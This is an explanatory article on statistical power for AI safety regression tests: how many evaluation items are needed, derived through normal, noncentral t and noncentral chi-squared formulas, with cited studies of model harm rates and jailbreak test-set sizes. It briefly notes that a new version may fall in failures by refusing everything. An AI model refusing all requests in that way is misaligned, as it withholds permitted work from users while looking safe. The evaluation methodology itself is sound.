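# How many evaluation items are needed to detect a safety regression between two versions of an AI model

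## What a safety regression test measures, and what power is

AI developers replace their models often, and a new version can be less safe than the one before it. To check, a developer or an outside evaluator gives the new version a set of items (single prompts, questions or tasks), and a grader (a person or another program) labels each response safe or unsafe. A version's failure rate is the share of items on which it behaves unsafely. A safety regression is a real rise in the failure rate from one version to the next, and a safety regression test compares the two versions' results to determine whether one has occurred.

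Safety regressions do happen. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports how often Google's openly downloadable Gemma models gave harmful responses to 400 plain harmful requests from the public test set HarmBench. The rate was 5.2% for Gemma 2, 11.3% for Gemma 3 and 4.6% for Gemma 4. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer* (2026) tracks the security of code that models write. In three model families (Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot), the gap between working code and secure code widened at the middle stage and later narrowed, so comparing only the first and newest versions would have missed the widening.

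An evaluator can only estimate a model's true failure rate from its score on a finite set of items, so part of any change in that score is due to chance. Power analysis calculates in advance how many items the evaluator needs to distinguish a real change from chance.

### Items as a sample

The few hundred prompts in a safety test matter mostly for what they indicate about the millions of other requests that users will send a new model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its statistical treatment of language model tests on this idea. It treats the test items as random draws from a "super-population", a hypothetical, infinite pool of items that could have been in the test. The true failure rates of the old and new versions, p_old and p_new, are their rates over the whole pool, and the test scores only estimate them.

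Two versions with equal true failure rates will therefore usually score differently. Suppose both fail 2% of the pool, and each answers its own random sample of 500 items. Each version fails 10 items on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, and about three times in ten the two counts differ by at least five. The measured failure rates then differ by at least one percentage point, which looks like a change in safety.

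Miller splits the luck into item luck (which items are on the list) and answer luck (which response the model gives, since language models pick their words partly at random). A version may have a 2% failure rate because 2% of prompts make it fail every time, or because each prompt has a 2% chance of making it fail. With one answer per item, the variance of the score in both cases is 0.02 × 0.98 divided by the number of items. The difference shows only when someone repeats the test on the same items. The version that always fails on the same prompts gets exactly the same score again, and the other generally doesn't.

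Giving both versions the same items removes much of the item luck, to the extent that the same items are hard for both. Answer luck remains, even with random word choice switched off. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped when unchanged models were re-run on fixed prompts in that setting. The usual explanation is that servers process many requests together, and the mix of requests slightly alters the arithmetic. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Phantom Gains*. An unchanged model switched between right and wrong on 8% of 200 maths problems with 64 concurrent requests, and on 2% when the requests went one at a time.

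A regression test reuses a fixed list of items, so an evaluator may reasonably want to know only whether the new version does worse on that list. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards institute NIST released in February 2026, calls performance on the list itself "benchmark accuracy" and performance across similar questions "generalized accuracy". Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy is smaller because it doesn't include the chance involved in which items were chosen. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

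For safety, the general rate seems the better target. Chen, Qian and Wang (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, reworded the prompts of a tool-calling benchmark without changing their meaning. Results varied 11 to 58 times as much under rewording as under re-runs of the same prompts. That benchmark doesn't measure safety, but if safety items behave at all similarly, a pass on one wording is weak evidence that the model would pass on another.

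One weakness of the population view is that people write safety items, often from templates, rather than drawing them at random from a population. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found that the prompts within two popular test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to ordinary user queries. Comparing two versions on such a test is still informative about prompts like those in it, but no sample-size formula can extend the result to everything users do.

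### Hypotheses, errors and the critical value

If an old version fails 2% of items and a new one fails 4%, the true difference Δ = p_new − p_old is 2 percentage points. In this example, if both versions answer the same items, 3% of the items flip from safe to unsafe and 1% flip from unsafe to safe. Both versions fail another 1% and pass the remaining 95%.

The rise doubles the number of unsafe responses, even though it sounds small. It is also easy to miss, because the 4% of items that flip is within the range that *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* gives for unchanged models. The direction of the flips distinguishes the two cases. Here, three times as many items flip to unsafe as to safe, whereas flips between re-runs of the unchanged models nearly cancelled out.

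A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, in this case that the new version is no worse and Δ is zero or less. The alternative hypothesis is that Δ is above zero. The evaluator then reduces all the results to a single number, the test statistic:

z = (observed failure rate of the new version − observed failure rate of the old version) / standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance alone produces. If z exceeds a critical value chosen before the test, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis and declares a regression. A common critical value is 1.645. The jump between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 gives a z of about 3.1, well above that value, if the two sets of 400 responses are treated as independent.

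Such a test can make two kinds of error. It can flag a regression when nothing got worse, and the probability of this when Δ is exactly zero is the significance level, α. It can also miss a real regression, with probability β, the miss rate. **Power** is 1 − β, the probability that the test flags a regression of a stated size when one exists. The defaults below are α = 0.05 and power 0.80, so the test flags an unchanged model one time in twenty and misses a real regression of the stated size one time in five. Both values are conventions, and a developer who considers the harm a missed regression could do may well want others.

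The critical value also depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided test looks for a change in either direction and splits α between the two tails, which raises the critical value from 1.645 to 1.96. That suits a comparison of two rival models, where either might be better. A regression test is naturally one-sided, because only a rise in failures would hold up a release. A two-sided test would need about 27% more items for the same power. In Kaur's example, distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided test.

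The evaluator has to pick the direction before seeing any results. Testing in whichever direction the scores moved doubles the false-alarm rate to 10%. A steep fall in failures is still worth investigating, since the grader may have broken or the new version may be refusing everything.

### Power as part of a shifted curve

We can picture the test as two bell curves on the same horizontal axis, which shows the value of z. The left-hand curve, centred on zero, shows how z would be distributed over many repetitions of the test if the two versions had the same failure rate. A vertical line marks the critical value, 1.645, and the 5% of the left-hand curve's area that lies to the right of it is α.

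The right-hand curve describes z when the regression is real. It has nearly the same shape as the left-hand curve, but its centre is shifted right by Δ divided by the standard error. In the running example, with 500 separate items for each version, the standard error is about 1.08 points, so a Δ of 2 points puts the centre at 1.86. The power is the area under this curve to the right of the line, about 58%. The other 42% lies to the left, among the results that unchanged models produce, and is the miss rate β.

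Adding items doesn't change Δ, but it shrinks the standard error, which moves the right-hand curve further to the right. With 900 items per version, the curve is centred at 2.49 and 80% of its area lies to the right of the line. Moving the line to the left would also raise power, but it would cause more false alarms. Statisticians call the distance the curve has moved the noncentrality parameter, and most of the work in a sample-size calculation is finding it for a particular design.

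A developer's statement that a change was "not statistically significant" is, on its own, weak evidence that safety did not regress. With 500 items per version, the test would miss a doubling of the failure rate 42% of the time.

### Four linked quantities

Significance level, power, Δ and the number of items hang together, and any three of them determine the fourth. To a good approximation, for separate random items,

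n = (z_α + z_β)² × V / Δ²

where n is the number of items per version, z_α is the critical value (1.645), z_β is the matching figure for the power (0.842 for 0.80), and V is the variance that one item from each version contributes, p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new). In the example V is 0.058 and n comes to about 900. V isn't a free choice, since the failure rates fix it, but the evaluator has to guess those rates beforehand or take them from earlier tests. Because Δ enters as a square, halving the regression that one wants to catch roughly quadruples the items.

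Often the list of items already exists, and the useful calculation is then the minimum detectable regression, which is the smallest Δ that a given design detects with the chosen power. People sometimes confuse it with the smallest observed gap that would count as significant. With 500 items per version, an observed gap of about 1.8 points is significant, but the true regression has to be 2.9 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

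| Items per version | Power to detect a rise from 2% to 4% | Minimum detectable regression from 2%, at power 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 8.3 points |
| 250 | 37% | 4.4 points |
| 500 | 58% | 2.9 points |
| 900 | 80% | 2.0 points |
| 2,000 | 98% | 1.3 points |

The figures in the top rows are rough because, with 100 items, the old version fails only two on average, and a bell curve approximates such small counts poorly.

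Miller does a similar calculation for graded scores, using a two-sided test in which both models answer the same questions. Detecting a 3-point difference took 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000. Official guidance has started to mention power. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells outside evaluators that the number of items affects power, which they can check with a power analysis. However, the guide mostly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing.

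### How small safety test sets are

Most public safety test sets have far fewer than 900 items. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that the commonly used collections of jailbreaking prompts (harmful requests for testing whether a model's safeguards fail) typically contain 100 to 500. Some studies used subsets of only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, usually to save computing time.

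Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reading the counts off a chart. On 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, o1 responded properly to 92.8% and Claude to 88.8%. For this 4-point gap, z was 1.55, below even the one-sided critical value. On 313 harmful prompts, the gap was nearly 9 points and z was 2.90.

Kaur computed the power of eight well-known suites, with 250 to 2,100 items each, to detect a halving of a 1% failure rate. Power ranged from 15% to 59%. The calculation is much the same for a regression from 0.5% to 1%. Kaur assumed the failure rate rather than using any model's measured rate, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. At a rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power.

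Some recent studies report the smallest effect they could have detected. *Mind the GAP* (2026), on AI agents that use tools, had about 252 results per model and condition and reports a minimum detectable effect of 10 to 13 percentage points. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak* (2026) used 313 shared prompts and could detect changes of 6 to 10 points. Both studies would probably have missed a regression from 2% to 4%.

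Small test sets also produce false regressions. Xu and colleagues tested whether a model had become less likely to refuse harmful requests after training on its own answers. They saw a 10-point drop in safety with 10 prompts, where one changed answer moves the rate by 10 points, but the drop disappeared with 50 prompts. Three replicates of the test then gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, so they claimed only that any real change was smaller than about 11 points.

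## Power for average scores: the noncentral t distribution

Many safety evaluations grade responses on a scale instead of passing or failing them. A grader might give 0 to a safe refusal, 1 to complete instructions for causing harm, and something in between to a vague or partly wrong answer. The evaluator compares the two versions' mean scores, and Δ is the difference between the true means.

Suppose the mean score in the running example rises from 0.02 to 0.04, so Δ is still 0.02. Both versions answer the same n items, and the evaluator subtracts the old version's score from the new version's score on each item. These n differences have a true mean of Δ and a true standard deviation of σ. We assume for now that σ is 0.10, although the result depends heavily on this value.

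In a real test the evaluator doesn't know σ and has to estimate it from the same n differences. The test statistic is

T = √n × D̄ / S

where D̄ is the average of the differences and S is their sample standard deviation. If the two versions are equally safe and the differences follow a bell curve, T follows Student's t distribution. This looks like the bell curve of the previous section with slightly heavier tails, because S is sometimes too small by chance and makes T too large. If there is a real regression, T follows a different curve, the noncentral t distribution, and the test's power is an area under it.

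### How a real difference shifts the t statistic

A variable has a noncentral t distribution if it has the form

T = (Z + δ) / √(V/ν)

Here Z is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. V, which stood for a per-item variance in the earlier formula, is now a chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom, the sum of the squares of ν independent standard normal variables. Z and V must be independent. The constant δ is the noncentrality parameter, and when it is zero, the distribution is the ordinary, or central, t distribution.

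R. A. Fisher first derived this distribution, according to *A Note on Computing Extreme Tail Probabilities of the Noncentral T Distribution* (2013). By 1968, it was well enough established for D. B. Owen to publish *A Survey of Properties and Applications of the Noncentral t-Distribution*. Besides using it for power, Scholz applies it to inspecting batches of manufactured goods in *Applications of the Noncentral t–Distribution* (2008).

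If the n differences are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean Δ and standard deviation σ, the form of the test statistic follows from three standard facts, which Scholz lists. The average D̄ is normal with mean Δ and standard deviation σ/√n. (n − 1)S²/σ² is chi-squared with n − 1 degrees of freedom, and D̄ and S are independent.

Now divide the top and bottom of T by σ. The top becomes √n × D̄/σ, which we can split into a random part and a fixed part:

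√n × D̄/σ = √n × (D̄ − Δ)/σ + √n × Δ/σ

The random part has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it is Z. The fixed part is δ. The bottom becomes S/σ, and if we write V for (n − 1)S²/σ², then S/σ equals √(V/(n − 1)). Putting the pieces together, T is a noncentral t variable with

δ = √n × Δ/σ and ν = n − 1

In the example, Δ/σ is 0.2, so 156 items give a δ of about 2.5. The formula is easy to remember because the noncentrality parameter generally looks like the test statistic, with the assumed true values in place of the estimates (SAS, *Introduction to Power and Sample Size Analysis*).

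A positive δ shifts the t curve to the right and also changes its shape. *Power Analysis* (2017) shows why with a simulated experiment in which the sample means centre on 28 and have a true standard deviation of 14. Dividing every mean by 14 gives a bell curve centred on 2. A t test instead divides each mean by an estimate of that standard deviation from the same sample, and the estimates vary. An underestimate increases T by more than an equally large overestimate reduces it, so the curve has a long right tail.

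The noncentral t distribution gets closer to a shifted normal curve as the number of items grows. For δ = 5, that curve has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1. *Non-central t distribution and the power of the t test* (Cousineau and Laurencelle, 2011) reports that T has a mean of 5.42 and a variance of 3.14 with 10 degrees of freedom, and a mean of 5.08 and a variance of 1.31 with 50.

### From a power target to a number of items

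The critical value now comes from the central t distribution. With 156 items and a one-sided α of 0.05 it is 1.655, against 1.645 for the bell curve. Power is the probability that the noncentral t variable exceeds it:

power = P(T with ν and δ > critical value of the central t with ν)

Strictly, the power of a two-sided test also includes the chance of a significant result in the wrong direction. Harrison and Brady (2004), in *Sample size and power calculations using the noncentral t-distribution*, leave out this chance because it is so small.

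This equation has no closed-form solution for n because δ, ν and the critical value all depend on n. The usual approach is to get a first guess from a simpler formula and then correct it.

The simpler formula comes from pretending that the evaluator knows σ. With many items S is close to σ, the bottom of the noncentral t is close to 1, and T behaves like Z + δ. The test flags a regression when Z + δ exceeds z_α, or equivalently when Z exceeds z_α − δ. For this to happen with probability 1 − β, the cut-off z_α − δ has to equal −z_β, so δ must be z_α + z_β. Substituting √n × Δ/σ for δ and solving for n gives

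n = (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / Δ²

This is the formula from the previous section, except that the variance is now that of the difference between the two versions' scores on a single item. Using this variance accounts for both versions answering the same items.

In the example, the formula gives (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.01/0.0004, or 154.6, which rounds up to 155 items. The search starts at n = 155, where δ is 2.490 and the noncentral t distribution gives a power of 79.8%, just under the target. It stops at n = 156, where the power reaches 80.0%. If σ were 0.20 instead of 0.10, about 620 items would be needed.

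Solving the same formula for the size of the regression gives the minimum detectable regression, (z_α + z_β) × σ/√n. With 500 items and σ = 0.10, a test can detect a rise of about 0.011 in the mean score with 80% power.

### Separate items for each version

Sometimes the two versions answer different items, for instance because the old results come from a test that nobody can re-run. The evaluator then compares two independent averages, and the noncentrality parameter becomes

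δ = Δ / √(σ_old²/n_old + σ_new²/n_new)

where σ_old and σ_new are the standard deviations of the two versions' own scores. If these are equal, ν is n_old + n_new − 2 and the noncentral t is exact for normal data. Tang (2018), in *A noniterative sample size procedure for tests based on t distributions*, works through a case where the means differ by half a standard deviation. A two-sided test needs 64 people or items in each group for 80% power. When one group's standard deviation is twice the other's, and the difference is half of the smaller one, the number rises to 159.

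Unequal variances are probably the norm in a safety regression. If most responses score 0 and the new version gives a few more harmful ones, both the mean and the variance of its scores rise. The usual t test for unequal variances estimates ν from the data with an approximate formula. The noncentral t then gives nearly the right power, and Tang points to a separate method for the exact value. *The two sample problem* (2010) derives exact distributions for this case and uses the same δ. The approximation is good enough for planning, where the hard part is guessing the two standard deviations.

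### When the t correction matters

The table compares the two methods for a test in which both versions answer the same items, with α = 0.05 and a target power of 0.80. The third column shows the actual power an evaluator would get by using the normal formula.

| Δ/σ | Items by the normal formula, two-sided | Actual power with that many | Items by the noncentral t, two-sided | Items by the noncentral t, one-sided |
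|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 197 | 79.8% | 199 | 156 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 78% | 34 | 27 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 68% | 10 | 8 |

The two-sided answers differ by two items in every row. Tang describes a correction by the statistician William Guenther that explains this gap. It adds z²/2 to the normal formula's result, where z is the critical value. For a two-sided α of 0.05, that is 1.96²/2, or 1.92, whatever the size of the difference to be detected. Two extra items are 1% of a 199-item test and 20% of a 10-item test.

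Guenther's correction makes the search unnecessary in nearly all cases, though it can fall slightly short in very small tests. In a two-group example from Tang, it leads to 10 subjects in total and a power of 79.05%. The correction also explains an older rule of thumb, mentioned by Harrison and Brady, of adding one subject per group at the 5% level and two at the 1% level. At the 1% level, the critical value is 2.576 and the correction is 3.3 subjects in total, or a little under two per group.

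Statisticians disagree somewhat about when the normal approximation is good enough. Cousineau and Laurencelle think it is not worth considering unless there are very many degrees of freedom. In their table, a one-sided test with 10 observations and δ = 2 has a power of 58%, but the normal approximation gives 64%. With 50 observations, the difference is about one percentage point. Harrison and Brady are less strict. In one of their examples, using the noncentral t raises the required sample size from 52 to 54, and they consider the normal result reliable at that size.

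For most safety evaluations the correction seems unnecessary, since two items in several hundred make no practical difference. It matters when the evaluator can afford only ten or twenty items, as with long agent tasks or attacks by human experts. It also matters when many items fall into a few groups, because the number of groups may then determine the degrees of freedom.

Some recent studies of language models do plan with the t distribution. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, uses the noncentral t to calculate the smallest difference its planned sets of paired prompts could detect, which is about 0.28 standard deviations with 100 pairs and about 0.45 with 40. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) based its sample size on a pilot in which the score rose by 0.119 with a standard deviation of 0.309.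 The t calculation gave 55 pairs per model, and the normal formula would have given 53.

### Miller's formula for language models

The normal formula is much older than language models. Miller introduced it to language model evaluation in 2024, in a version for two models that answer the same questions. This version splits σ² into variance from the choice of questions and variance from randomness in the models' answers, and it has terms for asking each question several times. If the answers have no randomness, the second part is zero and the formula reduces to the one derived above.

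Miller's 969-question example, which lies behind the advice to include at least 1,000, sets this variance at 1/9. With a two-sided α of 0.05 and power 0.80, the calculation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969

The noncentral t would raise 969 to 971.

The value 1/9 should be 1/12. Miller assumes that each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/12 per model, and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, which gives a covariance of 1/24. The variance of the difference is then 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, so the example needs about 727 questions. Miller calls the inputs fictional, so the error has little effect on the advice. Treating 1,000 as a general standard is a bigger mistake, because the right number depends on σ and on the difference that matters.

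The minimum detectable difference varies widely across real tests. *MedHELM* (2025) applied the inverted formula to 12 medical benchmarks, averaging over pairs of nine models, and found values from 0.008 to 0.087. On PrivacyDetection, perhaps the closest of the 12 to a safety test, the value was 0.040, twice the Δ of the running example.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses the formula to check published rankings. For each pair of models, Kotawala calculated how many questions a test would need to detect a gap as large as the observed one, and compared this with the number it had. MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, has 12,032 questions, which was too few for four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten. Kotawala describes Miller's formula as applying when the two models answer separate sets of questions, but Miller's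 derivation assumes they answer the same ones, and its variance term subtracts twice the covariance.

A test can find a statistically significant gap and still have too few items for 80% power. A gap that just reaches significance has a z of 1.96, but 80% power requires a δ of 2.80, so the test has (1.96/2.80)², or about half, of the items it would need.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's approach to more than two models using analysis of variance, which tests for any difference among several means. With only two models, such as an old version and a new one, its test statistic is the square of the paired t, so the t test gives the same result.

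### Scores that are not normal

The noncentral t distribution gives exact power only if the score differences are normally distributed. Safety scores are usually far from normal. They can't go below 0 or above 1, most may be exactly 0, and the few harmful responses form a long tail on one side.

The derivation relies on D̄ and S being independent, which is true only of normal data. In a safety test, the same few harmful responses raise both. Suppose that the two versions get the same score on 155 of the 156 items and the new version gets a worse score on the other one. Then T is exactly 1, whether that response became slightly worse or catastrophically worse, because D̄ and S grow in proportion. If nothing else changes, a single worse response therefore can't make this test flag a regression, but three equally bad ones can, because they give a T of 1.74.

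A mean score isn't designed to find single catastrophic answers, however many items the evaluation has, so an evaluator who cares about them has to look for them separately.

The standard defence of using the t test on scores that aren't normal is the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores is roughly normal anyway. The test does work tolerably well on large samples of many kinds of data, but how large the sample must be varies. The statistician Harold Hotelling complained of a "hazy tradition" that large numbers solve every problem of this kind. He noted that for any fixed sample size, the approximation is typically close in only part of the distribution's range. A test at α = 0.05 relies on the tails, and the more lopsided the scores, the more items it takes for the approximation to be accurate there.

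Kotawala's simulations show roughly how large the error is. In tests with 500 right-or-wrong questions, designed for 80% power, the better methods had a median power of 79% and were off by five or six percentage points in the worst case. For graded scores, Kotawala simulated a moderately skewed distribution and used a bootstrap test, which repeatedly redraws the items at random to see how much the average difference varies. The number of items it required was within 4% to 6% of the formula's answer.

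These results are reassuring for ordinary benchmarks, but they don't cover the typical safety test, where nearly all scores are 0. The simulated models answered between 50% and 90% of questions correctly, and the graded scores averaged about two-thirds. The formula could easily be less accurate for a safety test, so a careful evaluator would simulate the test with realistic scores before relying on the formula.

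Scholz recommends checking whether data are normal by plotting the sorted values against those expected from a normal distribution and looking for a straight line. With samples of 8, however, even normal data can produce strongly curved plots. The check is therefore weakest in small tests, where the difference between the t and normal formulas matters most. It works in large tests, but the evaluator often already knows that the scores aren't normal because many of them are zero.

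A sensible compromise is to use the t distribution for planning and a test with fewer assumptions for the analysis, as *Qistas* does. Its test randomly reverses the signs of the differences many times and counts how often the resulting average is as large as the observed average. This doesn't require normally distributed data. For scores that are only right or wrong, Mandujano Reyes treats the standard tests as approximate and advises confirming their results with a method based on ranks or one designed for binary data.

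### Where the standard deviation comes from

Using the wrong value of σ affects power far more than the choice between the t and normal formulas. The required number of items grows with σ², so underestimating σ by 30% roughly halves the calculated sample size. In the running example, if σ is 0.13 rather than 0.10, the test with 156 items has 61% power instead of 80%.

The estimate of σ usually comes from a pilot, a small trial run of the evaluation. Suppose a pilot with 30 items gives a standard deviation of 0.10. Even if the differences were normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for σ would run from about 0.08 to 0.13, and the number of items needed could be anywhere from about 100 to 280. With skewed scores the uncertainty is larger, and the pilot tends to underestimate σ, which leads to an evaluation with too few items. If one item in 50 produces a large difference, a pilot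 with 30 items has a better than even chance of containing no such items, and its estimate of σ will then be much too small.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises estimating the sample size from a pilot and then adding a margin, but does not specify the margin's size. One way to set it is to plan with a cautious value of σ, such as the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval. For the 30-item pilot, this raises the required sample size from 156 to about 200, which seems a modest increase.

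A pilot is a much worse source for Δ. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* took both the difference and the standard deviation from its pilot. If the true difference had been half as large as the pilot's, the study would have needed 214 pairs per model instead of 55. For a safety regression, Δ should instead be the smallest worsening that would change the decision to release the model, which no pilot can determine.

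Without a pilot, the limits of the scale still give an upper bound on σ. Each difference is at most 1 in absolute value, so its square is no larger than its absolute value. The mean absolute difference can't exceed the sum of the two mean scores, which is 0.06 in the example. So σ² is at most 0.06 − 0.02², or 0.0596, and n is at most about 920. The bound is reached only if every score is 0 or 1 and the two versions never fail on the same item. Partial marks and shared failures both reduce n, but without data the evaluator can't tell by how much.

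## Power for pass/fail counts: the noncentral chi-squared distribution

When a grader only labels responses safe or unsafe, a comparison of two versions produces four counts. Suppose each version answers a separate set of 500 items, and the old version fails 10 while the new version fails 20.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| New version | 20 | 480 | 500 |

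The statistician Karl Pearson published the usual test for such a table in 1900. It compares each count with the count one would expect if the versions were equally safe. Overall, 30 of the 1,000 responses are unsafe, so each version should have about 15 unsafe responses and 485 safe ones. Pearson's statistic squares each gap, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

X² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 25/15 + 25/15 + 25/485 + 25/485 = 3.44

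If the versions are equally safe, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It has one degree of freedom because, given the row and column totals, any one count determines the other three. X² would then exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. Its value here is below 3.84, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level, even though the new version failed twice as often.

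When p_new is higher than p_old, X² approximately follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution. We need this distribution to calculate how often the test misses a real regression.

### Squared normals with nonzero means

Take k independent normal variables, each with variance 1, and let their means be μ₁, μ₂ and so on up to μ_k. The sum of their squares has a noncentral chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom and noncentrality parameter

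λ = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_k²

If all the means are zero, this is the central chi-squared distribution from the denominator of the t statistic. The individual means matter only through λ, because the joint distribution of k independent normals with equal variances is symmetric in every direction around its center, so only the center's distance from the origin affects the sum of squares. Some textbooks define λ as half the sum of the squared means or as the square root of that sum, so it is worth checking the definition before using a published table.

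The mean and variance follow from writing each variable as Z + μ, where Z is standard normal. Its square is Z² + 2μZ + μ². The average of this is 1 + μ². Its variance is 2 from the first term plus 4μ² from the second, since the two are uncorrelated. Adding up all k variables gives

mean = k + λ and variance = 2(k + 2λ)

So a real effect moves the curve to the right and widens it. With one degree of freedom and λ = 7.85, a value used below, the mean is 8.85 and the standard deviation is 5.8, compared with 1 and 1.4 for the central distribution.

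The noncentral distribution is also a mixture of central ones, which gives a way to calculate power by hand. If J follows a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of independent random events) with mean λ/2, then a draw from a central chi-squared distribution with k + 2J degrees of freedom is noncentral chi-squared. For k = 1 and λ = 7.85, J is 0 about 2% of the time, and a central chi-squared with one degree of freedom then exceeds 3.84 with probability 5%. J is 4 about 20% of the time, and with nine degrees of freedom the probability is 92%. Averaging these probabilities over all values of J, weighted by how likely each value is, gives a power of 80%.

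This calculation was tedious before computers, so Patnaik (1949), in *The Non-Central Chi-2-Distribution and F-Distribution and Their Applications*, approximated the noncentral distribution by a constant times a central chi-squared with adjusted degrees of freedom, which can be looked up in ordinary tables. For λ = 7.85, matching the mean and variance gives 1.89 times a central chi-squared with 4.7 degrees of freedom. The resulting power is about 81%, which is close enough for planning.

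### Pearson's test as a squared z-test

With two versions and two outcomes, Pearson's test is the two-sided z-test in another form. To see this, write p̂_old and p̂_new for the observed failure rates and p̂ for the observed rate in all 2n responses. Because the totals are fixed, the gap between the observed and the expected count has the same size in all four cells, n(p̂_new − p̂_old)/2. Two cells have the expected count np̂ and two have n(1 − p̂), so

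X² = [n(p̂_new − p̂_old)/2]² × [2/(np̂) + 2/(n(1 − p̂))] = n(p̂_new − p̂_old)² / (2p̂(1 − p̂))

The right-hand side is the square of

z = (p̂_new − p̂_old) / √(2p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This is the z from the first section, except that the standard error now comes from the pooled failure rate. Since 3.84 is 1.96², X² exceeds its critical value of 3.84 exactly when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Squaring removes the sign of the difference in failures, so a chi-squared test flags an improvement in safety as readily as an equally large regression. If the new version had failed 10 items and the old version 20, X² would still be 3.44.

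When the regression is real, z is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is Δ divided by the standard error. By the definition above, z² is then noncentral chi-squared with one degree of freedom, and λ is the square of that mean:

λ = nΔ² / (2p̄(1 − p̄))

where p̄ is the average of p_old and p_new. This is X² with the true rates in place of the observed ones, much as δ resembled the t statistic.

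The power is the chance that z lands beyond either critical value:

power = P(Z > 1.96 − √λ) + P(Z < −1.96 − √λ)

The second term, for significant results in the wrong direction, is about one in a million at 80% power.

The University of Toronto lecture slides *Non-Central Chi-squared* (2016) compare the normal and noncentral chi-squared power calculations for a taste test in which the true share of consumers who prefer a new coffee blend is 60% and the null hypothesis is 50%. With 100 consumers, both give a power of 53.24%. Of 10,000 simulated taste tests, 53.5% were significant.

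### The number of items, two-sided and one-sided

In the running example, Δ is 0.02 and p̄ is 0.03, so each item per version adds 0.0004/0.0582, or 0.00687, to λ. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs λ = (1.96 + 0.842)² = 7.85 for 80% power. Dividing 7.85 by 0.00687 gives about 1,140 items per version.

A regression test should be one-sided. To make Pearson's test one-sided, the evaluator uses the 10% critical value, 2.71, and declares a regression only if X² exceeds it and the new version has the higher failure rate. If the versions are equally safe, X² exceeds 2.71 in 10% of tests, and the new version does worse in half of those, so the false-alarm rate is 5%. This is equivalent to the one-sided z-test, whose critical value is 1.645, because 1.645² is 2.71. In the table of counts at the start of this section, X² is 3.44 and the new version does worse, so the one-sided test does flag a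 regression.

The one-sided test needs λ = (1.645 + 0.842)² = 6.18, which gives the same 900 items per version as the first section's formula. With 900 items per version, the two-sided test has only 70% power. In software that offers only a chi-squared test, entering a significance level of 0.10 gives the result for a one-sided test at 0.05.

| Power | λ, two-sided | Items per version, two-sided | λ, one-sided | Items per version, one-sided |
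|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.85 | 1,142 | 6.18 | 900 |
| 0.90 | 10.51 | 1,529 | 8.56 | 1,246 |
| 0.95 | 12.99 | 1,891 | 10.82 | 1,575 |

In a one-sided test, reducing the chance of missing this regression from one in five to one in twenty therefore requires 75% more items.

The sign works only because a test with one degree of freedom has just two directions in which the results can depart from the null hypothesis. Cohen (1988) points out in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* that with more degrees of freedom there are many directions, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. This is a problem for evaluations that cover many harm categories.

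### Cohen's w and the total number of responses

Many power calculators don't ask for failure rates or for λ. They ask for w, an effect size from Cohen's book. For each cell of the table, let P₀ be the share of all responses that would fall there under the null hypothesis and P₁ the share under the alternative. Then

w = √( Σ (P₁ − P₀)² / P₀ )

With equal numbers of items, the running example has these shares:

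| | P₀ | P₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, unsafe | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Old version, safe | 0.485 | 0.490 |
| New version, unsafe | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| New version, safe | 0.485 | 0.480 |

This gives w = 0.059. The formula is Pearson's statistic with shares in place of counts, so multiplying w² by the number of responses gives the noncentrality parameter:

λ = N·w²

N is the total number of responses from both versions, so N = 2n and w² = Δ²/(4p̄(1 − p̄)). Solving for N with λ = 7.85 gives 2,284 responses, or 1,142 per version as before. An evaluator who mistakes N for the number per version will run twice as many items as necessary.

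Cohen called a w of 0.10 small, 0.30 medium and 0.50 large, but advised readers not to take these labels too literally. The labels are badly misleading for rare failures. In a two-by-two table, w equals the correlation between the row and column variables, which here are the version and the outcome. That correlation is tiny in the running example because nearly all responses from both versions are safe. A "small" effect would raise a 2% failure rate to 5.9%, and a "medium" one would raise it to 21%.

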